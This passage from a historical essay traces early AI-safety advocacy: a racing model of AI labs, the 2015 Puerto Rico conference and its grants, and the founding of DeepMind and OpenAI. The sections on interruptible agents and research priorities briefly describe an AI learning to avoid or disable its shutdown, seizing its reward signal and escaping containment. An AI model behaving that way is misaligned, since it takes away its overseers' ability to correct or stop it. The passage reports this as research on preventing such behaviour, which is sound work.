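The leader can therefore keep its lead with a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, capped at 1. If it is ahead by 0.3, the maximum is 0.3 when *e* = 1 and 0.6 when *e* = 0.5.

To see why, suppose the leader tries a safety level of 0.5. At *e* = 1, the trailing team gets nothing by losing, so it will accept a safety level just below 0.2 to win. At *e* = 0.5, losing is worth 0.25 and winning at most 0.2, so it doesn't try to overtake the leader.

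The model has two other versions, which differ in what the teams know.

In one version of the model, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *se*ε/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it would now win with a less safe AI, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

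In the other version, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Its best choice is then *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. For two teams at *e* = 1, the formula gives half of *x*.

With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
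| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest in both columns when they know neither their own strength nor their rival's. Danger doesn't always rise as teams learn more about one another, although the paper's abstract says it does. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own strength. A leader that knows its rival's strength takes large risks only if the rival is close behind, whereas a weak team that doesn't know takes risks even if its rival is far weaker.

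More competitors usually increase the risk. With full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The risk falls when skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

### What a principle can change in a race

Signing a statement doesn't change these calculations. If both teams endorse the common good principle and nothing else changes, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can still sustain a safety level of only 0.3 at full enmity, because its rival would gain by undercutting anything higher.

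The principle could help if it reduced enmity. A team that expected its rival's AI to benefit everyone would mind less if it lost, and the example above shows that halving *e* doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain. But the team would have to believe its rival, and a rival that meant to keep the benefits for itself could sign just as easily. Armstrong and colleagues suggested other ways to build trust, such as sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Mergers would also reduce the number of competitors.

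Penalties could change the outcome even between enemies. The original model has no penalties, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law requires a safety level of 0.5 and fines any team 0.2 for going below it. At full enmity, the trailing team would have to drop to 0.2 to beat a leader that complied, and the fine would cancel everything it gained by winning. The leader could then keep to 0.5, up from 0.3 without the fine. This is a level 4 norm, which is binding and carries a penalty for breach.

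FHI researchers later proposed a contract that could change the payoffs. In *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, 2020), they noted that few proposals had turned companies' ethical principles into legal commitments. Under their clause, a company would promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. This would make winning less valuable to the company and losing less bad for everyone else. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a clause to a model of competition between AI companies and identified two difficulties. Companies need a reason to sign, and they must believe that the others will pay.

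The model also gives outsiders a reason to be careful about demanding openness. If rivals publish how capable their systems are, they may discover that the race is close and take more risks. This concern doesn't apply to publishing safety methods, which would make it easier for every team to be careful.

The model does not predict what a real company will do, since nobody can measure *e* or μ for an AI laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues listed several refinements they had left out, including uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Brundage questioned that assumption in comments included in *Superintelligence 28*. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. In those cases a developer could take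 more precautions out of self-interest.

Toby Ord, also of FHI, was more optimistic about the race itself. His unpublished note *AI races* used another simple model to argue that companies were unlikely to end up with very low safety, because they would all prefer other arrangements. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement to publish safety research.

The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, and this assumption matters more for judging outsiders. Real developers can underestimate the danger, and they will then take risks that are mistakes by the model's standards. Outsiders could make such developers more careful by persuading them that the danger is real, without changing how they feel about their rivals or what they gain by winning. MIRI and FHI put much of their effort into this kind of persuasion,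 which the model cannot represent.

### An off switch for machines that learn

FHI also worked directly with DeepMind. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, addressed the shutdown problem for reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owners wanted to protect it from the rain, but they have taught it to avoid the more important job. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

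Armstrong's indifference method is meant to cancel this effect by adjusting the reward. Orseau and Armstrong instead made the interruption temporarily override the robot's choice of action, as if the robot had decided to stop. They called a robot "safely interruptible" if it still learned, in the long run, to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The robot also had to keep exploring, so interruptions could not succeed every time at first, but their success rate could rise towards 100%.

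They then proved which learning methods meet this standard. Q-learning, a common method, already does. When it estimates how good an action is, it assumes that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, even a forced one, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Sarsa can meet the standard with a small change, which is to use the action it would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

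Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result, one that holds on average over time, for an idealised learner that no real computer could run. They traced the fear that a superintelligent machine might resist being shut down to Omohundro and Bostrom, and presented the result as a counterexample.

The proofs assume that the designers have chosen the right reward, and the results for Q-learning and Sarsa apply only where the robot can recover from any mistake and keep trying every action indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all learning methods could be made safe in this way. They also left open the case of a planned shutdown, which the robot should prepare for instead of ignoring.

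The title of the university's announcement, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, overstated what the paper had proved. MIRI (2016) called the press coverage "often hyperbolic". The paper shows that, within two years of Bostrom's book, a researcher at a leading developer thought the shutdown problem worth studying, but it contains no experiments on real robots and no promise by DeepMind to build its systems this way.

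### How much influence did FHI have?

Sandberg wrote FHI's final report as an insider and admits that it is not impartial. He credits the institute with helping make technical AI safety a credible field, and with giving AI governance a name and a research plan from 2017. He adds that FHI was often not the only early group, and others did most of the work to build some of the fields it entered.

*AI*, the University of Oxford's case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, claimed that FHI's work had changed public understanding, philanthropy, government policy and the policies of AI companies. Universities submit these studies to get credit for their influence, so Oxford had a reason to present FHI's record favourably.

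The evidence of the institute's influence is strongest for philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI, roughly 65 times what the whole safety field spent in 2014. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier called MIRI's aim unsafe, named *Superintelligence* as one of the things that convinced him the risk was important. Burden et al. say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the wider growth in research and funding. Neural networks were improving rapidly in the same years, which would have drawn attention to AI anyway.

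Journalists have also found that FHI's influence was mainly outside universities. Anthony (2024), in the critical article *'Eugenics on steroids'*, writes that FHI made its name beyond academia, especially among Silicon Valley's billionaires. Ough is more sympathetic, though Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, also funds the magazine that published his article.

FHI won policy recommendations from legislators, but these did not bind AI developers. After Cotton-Barratt gave evidence in 2016, a House of Commons committee called for a standing commission to establish principles for AI and advise on any regulation it needed.

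Oxford's claim about AI companies has the weakest support. The evidence is largely talks (including one Bostrom gave at DeepMind in September 2014), the paper on interruptible agents, and a 2020 report on how developers could prove their claims about safety. OpenAI said it would adopt several of that report's recommendations, but it had also led the work on the report. Oxford names Brundage as the leader of FHI's contribution, but he had left FHI in August 2018, according to the case study's own staff list.

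## How did the 2015 Puerto Rico conference win over AI researchers?

By the end of 2014, MIRI and FHI had persuaded some AI researchers, such as Russell, but critics could still say that the profession as a whole was unconcerned. In his Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander recalls that around 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. Once Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had spoken up about it, people instead told him that the real experts still disagreed.

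FLI made that answer much harder to give in January 2015, when it was about eight months old. It recruited leading AI researchers to plan a conference on the future of their field, then asked them to endorse nothing stricter than more research.

### A private meeting, planned with the builders

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January at a hotel in San Juan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for it.

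The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme and the organisers. Five of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked for Google or Microsoft: DeepMind's three founders (Google had bought the company a year earlier), Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The committee also included Russell, Bart Selman and the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, but nobody from MIRI or FHI.

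AI researchers could hardly dismiss the meeting as the work of amateurs when people of this standing had planned it. But the planners' role also makes the conference weaker evidence of what outsiders can do alone, because the companies that a safety norm would have bound helped choose the topics. It is unknown whether those companies steered the meeting away from rules for developers. The organisers invited no reporters and applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

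Most of the programme covered less exotic subjects than superintelligence. The first day included talks on law and economics and a long discussion of jobs. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others spoke about how and when someone might create human-level AI, and the organisers asked everyone to hold questions about machines' goals until the afternoon. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel that included Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. The 2009 AAAI panel, chaired by Horvitz and Selman, had included nobody from MIRI or FHI, so bringing Yudkowsky and Bostrom together with Selman and Legg was a real change.

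The last morning covered law and ethics. The organisers asked how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers" and who should be liable when an autonomous system does harm, but not whether a developer should hold back a system it could not control. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, was on the panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also lists a senior manager from Google's public policy team and the head of executive communications for its research division among the attendees. Google apparently saw the subject as a matter of policy and reputation as well as science.

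### What the signatories asked for

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and its signatories did not commit to doing anything.

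The details were in a longer paper with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015). They began with near-term questions, such as how to forecast job losses and who should pay when a self-driving car crashes. They then divided the technical work into four problems, and used the same four headings for the AI of the near future and for much more capable systems later:

| Problem | Near-term example | Long-term example |
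|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a self-driving car's software is safe | Checking a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Validity: is the specification what people want? | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, keeps dumping its dirt and collecting it again | A capable system seizes control of the signal that rewards it |
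| Security: can anyone tamper with it? | Hackers | Containing an AI that might attack from the inside |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Handing a car back to its driver | A system that avoids being switched off |

The arrangement makes the fears of MIRI and FHI look like harder versions of familiar engineering problems. A researcher who had never worried about an intelligence explosion would recognise the vacuum cleaner example. Much of the right-hand column came from MIRI. Nate Soares recalls in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* that MIRI compiled its technical agenda for the conference and that the priorities document cites it extensively. The document includes the shutdown problem and the term "corrigible".

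Russell and colleagues justified long-term work by arguing that nobody could be confident that the chance of human-level AI was negligible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They did not claim that human-level AI was near, or even likely, but wrote that a modest investment in safety research made sense, just as home insurance does for someone whose house will probably never burn down.

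The comparison with insurance is a little generous. An insurer pays out after a fire, but safety research, like a smoke alarm, is useful only if it works. If a £400,000 house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down each year, an alarm that halves the chance saves £400 a year on average, and a broken alarm saves nothing. The argument also extends beyond research, since a high enough chance of disaster would justify delaying a dangerous system.

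On policy, Russell and colleagues asked which measures were worth studying and how to judge them. Their criteria included whether a measure was enforceable and whether it would avoid stifling desirable technology. They recommended no particular measure and no limit on what anyone could build. They wrote that AI researchers had a "duty" to ensure that AI's effects were beneficial, and they rejected the label "anti-AI".

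### Why sceptics and believers both signed

Just over 70 people had signed the letter when it came out, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A day later, the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) put the number in the hundreds. The version of the priorities paper that *AI Magazine* printed that winter gives nearly 7,000, FLI's annual report gives 8,600, and the letter's web page now shows 11,251. The annual report does not separate AI researchers from other scientists in its total, so the individual names are better evidence of AI researchers' support.

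The signatories came from most of the industry. Besides DeepMind's founders, they included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever of Google; a vice-president of IBM; and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yudkowsky signed, as did Goertzel, who had rejected MIRI's "Scary Idea", and Hibbard, who had quarrelled with Yudkowsky over regulation.

The letter's signatories had different worries. Selman, one of the organisers, told Popular Science in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that one purpose of the letter was to calm the press. He said of superintelligence that "it's not that big of a worry for us", though he thought a few people should study it as an open question. He was more concerned about ordinary software that reached its goals in unexpected ways, such as a mortgage company's system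 that broke privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Musk, who had signed the same letter, said that week that humanity might not recover from some of the possible outcomes.

*What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes Alexander's observation that the sceptics and the believers disagreed little about what to do. By his account, both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The sceptics put more emphasis on avoiding panic and bans, and the believers on starting the work.

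This agreement was real, but it covered only a small first step and did not settle the underlying dispute. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed the letter and later argued publicly that superintelligence was not a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to him in MIT Technology Review, objected that a catastrophe more than 25 years away is still worth preparing for. If FLI had asked for a rule that applied only if superintelligence was dangerous, it would probably have lost Etzioni's support, and perhaps Selman's too.

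Some journalists made the open letter sound stronger than it was. Statt (2015), in the CNET story *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, called it a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told *Popular Science* that the organisers had wanted to show AI researchers as responsible people, and was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence.

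FLI was able to get researchers to support a ban in a different area. Later in 2015 it worked with Russell and others on a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed, including six past presidents of AAAI. But that ban would have mainly restricted armies, and few signatories would have had to change their own work.

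### Where Musk's money went

Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI on 15 January, four days after the letter came out. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed. The gift was large for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, so Musk had promised enough to run both for five years.

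FLI set aside $6 million for a first round of grants. About 300 applicants asked for a total of roughly $100 million, and reviewers invited the strongest quarter to send full proposals. Open Philanthropy then added $1.186 million because it thought that good projects would otherwise miss out. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners. It put the total at $7.1 million, though the grants listed in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. This selection shows the range:

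| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety and ethics when people and machines decide together | $275,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
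| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | AI that acts as a human overseer would have wanted | $50,000 |

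The summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* show how much the projects differed. MIRI planned to improve its toy models of a correctable AI. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, thought that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines rested on unrealistic assumptions, and proposed testing each small change against experience instead. Another team worked on the problem of software that takes requests too literally, such as a program that might return just "a" when asked for a word that starts with the letter "a".

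Many of the grants went to people who had attended the conference. Thirteen of the 37 lead recipients appear in its group photograph, and three of them (Russell, Rossi and Selman) had sat on the organising committee. No AI company received a grant, so the grants placed no obligations on developers. Wooldridge's code of ethics was perhaps the funded project closest to a norm for developers, and it received less than 2% of the money.

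### What the grants changed

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after a year and a half. By FLI's count, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities paper and since joined Open Philanthropy, judged four of the projects especially likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they probably would not have happened without the grants.

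Eight other grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that these people would have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. The reviewers had low confidence in these judgements. They were also not independent, since Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme and Dewey had helped FLI run it.

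They had also become more worried that some academics had described their existing work as safety research to get a grant. The small budgets may have made this more tempting. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers would have expected one graduate student to cost.

The grants also did less than they could have for the kind of AI that companies were building. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), written when GiveWell and Open Philanthropy still shared staff, noted that deep learning, which uses neural networks, was somewhat under-represented. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and GiveWell suspected that the small grant sizes were part of the reason.

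The best-documented effect outside the programme was at the US National Science Foundation, which funds research. An official there contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed the agency to include language like FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the letter and grants had influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence that they had.

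Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and would co-found Anthropic six years later, helped choose the winners. He argued for eleven proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the work might have deepened Amodei's involvement in AI safety, but was not confident of that.

### Research without obligations

After the conference and the letter, the idea that AI researchers should work on safety was at level 2 (endorsement in words) among people who ran major laboratories. It had reached level 3 at some universities, where researchers were doing the work, though many of them had grants to do it. MIRI also gained access to companies. Its *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that MIRI had been building relationships with DeepMind and the AI start-up Vicarious since the conference.

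FLI deserves only part of the credit. Like Selman, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the new interest to rapid progress in AI, which had made distant effects on society seem pressing. The conference came at the right moment and gave researchers a respectable statement to sign.

Norms for developers did not advance in the same way. MIRI's rule that developers should solve safety first was still at level 1. The signatories had not asked any company to test its systems, publish its safety work or delay a project. Leaders who signed did not commit their companies to employing any safety researchers.

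## Did outside warnings help to create DeepMind and OpenAI?

Shane Legg and Elon Musk took part in the Puerto Rico session on an intelligence explosion in January 2015. Legg had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Musk would co-found OpenAI that December. Each knew the outsiders' arguments about superintelligence before he helped found a lab to build AGI. If those arguments are part of the reason the two labs exist, the years before 2021 are weaker evidence of how well outsiders can influence developers who are indifferent to their concerns. The outsiders may also have sped up the race to build AGI that they feared.

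### How DeepMind found its first investor

Legg came from the small group of people who openly tried to build AGI when the aim was unfashionable. He worked as a software engineer before his doctorate, and the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg* lists Webmind, Ben Goertzel's start-up, among his employers. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky came to New York in 2000 to persuade Webmind to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing. Yudkowsky also co-founded an institute to build AI that year, which made him a would-be competitor of Webmind.

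Legg finished his doctorate in 2008, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence", and then won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize. Wood (2009) mentions the prize in *Machine super intelligence*, which announces a lecture that Legg was to give at Birkbeck College in London. The last question on Legg's outline was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

He gave the lecture to about 50 people on 31 October 2009, and his final slide described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, sets out its three assumptions:

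- Desktop computers that perform a thousand trillion operations a second are widely available.
- Researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network.
- Researchers understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

Legg expected that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers about a thousand times as fast as the desktop machines, and a superintelligence might suddenly appear. He expected that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then.

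Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which seemed very hard because so many groups worked independently in different countries. The other was to look for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which seemed reckless. Legg did neither, and about a year later he co-founded a company to build AGI. A commenter on Wood's report hinted at one possible justification, that people may be able to make AI friendly only once they understand how AGI works, but added that by then it might be too late.

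Demis Hassabis, who met Legg at University College London in 2009, got his ambition from other sources. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, traces it to his childhood as a chess prodigy. On a trip to Japan in 1997, three years before Yudkowsky's institute existed, Hassabis talked about building a program that would beat the best human Go player. He then planned his career around AI, running a games studio and taking a doctorate in neuroscience, and by 2010 he needed money.

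Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference, and in August 2010 he gave a talk there, in San Francisco, on a neuroscience approach to building AGI. Hodson writes that the talk was a pretext for a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

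Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, but he was not acting on a warning. At the previous year's Summit, MIRI's conference, he had said that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. The conference helped DeepMind by gathering people who believed that AGI was possible, including some who wanted it sooner.

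Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded FLI, invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds through his fund and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake gave him access to the founders but very little formal power over them. People sometimes name him alongside Thiel as DeepMind's original backer, but he has corrected this, saying his fund took no part in the first round.

DeepMind therefore had one founder who had lectured on the danger, another whose main interest was intelligence itself, and a first investor who was impatient for AGI. The founders did take safety seriously enough to make an ethics board part of the deal when Google bought the company for $600 million in 2014.

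### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

The outsiders' influence on OpenAI is easier to document, because a lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. Musk and Sam Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", set up so that the technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and said the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

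Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would start with seven to ten people and aim to create the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed five overseers: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz of Open Philanthropy. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

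Altman accepted the outsiders' premise that AGI could be dangerous, but he concluded that well-meaning people should build it first, whereas MIRI thought a project that could not produce a correctable AI should give up. His argument depends on two claims that are not defended in the emails: that nobody could stop or delay AI, and that a second serious competitor would do less harm than leaving Google in front.

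In the June email, Altman also proposed delaying a more direct attempt at a norm, the public letter about regulation that he and Musk had been planning. He thought it best to get the lab going first, and he offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. He had a tactical reason, since he expected more people to support the letter once it was out, but the lab had become the priority.

Rivalry with DeepMind was part of OpenAI from the beginning. When Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted the launch announcement around $100 million, Musk told him to say $1 billion so that they would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later told Musk that they too wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.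 Legg had co-founded DeepMind while worried about superintelligence, and other people with similar worries were now organising against it because they saw it as a threat.

Outside criticism reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk an essay from the blog *Slate Star Codex* that questioned OpenAI's plan to share its work openly. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the objection as a concern that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build unsafe AI, if AI suddenly became far more capable and safe AI was harder to build. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that everyone should share the benefits but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He also noted that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied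 "Yup" to his message.

Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that in November 2015 Altman had also proposed requiring board approval to release any dangerous technology. The founders clearly thought about safety before they had built anything. They treated it as a reason to build AGI themselves and as a constraint on how they built it, but never as a reason to wait.

### What the 2026 trial revealed

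Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity by turning it into a business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the founders had to explain under oath why they had started the lab.

*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had predicted that AI would bring utopia and called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours people over digital life-forms, in an argument. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark. His account is probably too simple. Musk placed the conversation in 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. The account also leaves out Altman, who had proposed the lab to Musk and given a broader reason for it.

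Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said that Musk had at first wanted 90% of the shares in a planned for-profit arm and had suggested that control might pass to his children. Musk's lawyers responded with Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman wrote in August 2017 about a chance to "get out from Elon" and about how the change could make him a billion dollars.

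The most relevant testimony concerned a staff meeting in February 2018, when Musk announced that he was leaving to pursue AGI at Tesla. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told the court that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what others would do with it. Achiam objected that racing was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed with praise for his stand on safety. Brockman recalled Musk arguing that there was no point in the sheep worrying about safety if the wolves did not.

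If Achiam and Brockman remembered the meeting accurately, Musk's fear of AI had become an argument for taking less care. The Future of Humanity Institute's racing model predicts this for a team that is behind and fears its rival's success. But the witnesses had a lot at stake. Achiam's holding in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion, while Musk owned a competitor, xAI. The founders' emails from 2015 are better evidence of why they started OpenAI, because they wrote them before they had anything to fight over.

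Later documents from the case show more ordinary commercial motives. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do so before another company did, and thought the release would make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

The trial did not settle these questions. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) points out that the jury answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on the accusations. Musk said he would appeal, but the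 judge suggested that this might be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, the broadcaster DW reported. She had also made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Altman made the accusation most memorably in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the message, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

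The case is stronger if it includes the other outsiders, because people who feared AGI helped start three companies that were trying to build it. Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference where Hassabis met Thiel, whose money made up 70% of DeepMind's first funding. DeepMind's progress then alarmed Musk and Altman, who had read Bostrom's book, and they founded OpenAI as a rival. Researchers who thought OpenAI was not careful enough later left to found Anthropic.

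Warnings about superintelligence always risked encouraging people to pursue it. To persuade readers that it is dangerous, a writer first has to persuade them that it is possible and enormously powerful, and some will conclude that they should own it themselves.

In the racing model, a new lab can make disaster much more likely. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose complete safety. Suppose a third team joins because it thinks a rival's victory would mean dictatorship, and enmity rises to 1 for all three. Each team's best safety level then falls to one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The numbers are only illustrative, but founding a lab out of distrust adds a team and raises enmity, which are the model's two main dangers.

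Altman was not a neutral judge of Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky had been criticising OpenAI and its competitors in public, and Smoking Robot treats Altman's message as a retort. As the head of OpenAI, Altman also had an interest in saying that his fiercest critic had helped to start it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the claim that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI's founding, but cites only Altman for it. Altman's emails to Musk in May and June 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may still have influenced Altman through his writing, since emails about salaries and governance wouldn't show that.

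The claim about DeepMind is better supported, because Mallaby's account of the introduction to Thiel does not depend on Altman.

Yudkowsky has blamed Musk, saying that the people working towards AGI were beginning to cooperate until Musk launched OpenAI and turned their work into a contest over who would control AGI. This only partly defends the outsiders. Musk had taken some of his fears from Bostrom and had spoken at FLI's conference, so the outsiders had helped to shape his views. Yudkowsky's account also does not explain DeepMind's funding.

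Others defend the result, arguing that without the warnings AGI would have come from hedge funds, or from large technology companies that never thought about the danger, and that founders who worry are better than founders who don't. That is plausible if the founders' concern lasts once they are competing, but Musk's reported remark about sheep and wolves suggests that it may not.

### Would similar labs have appeared anyway?

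The accusation matters only if AI would have advanced more slowly without the outsiders. DeepMind might have started without them. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since the 1990s, and Hodson reports that he had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. He might also have found another investor, but he spent a year trying to reach this one, and few investors in 2010 would have funded a company that promised AGI and had no product.

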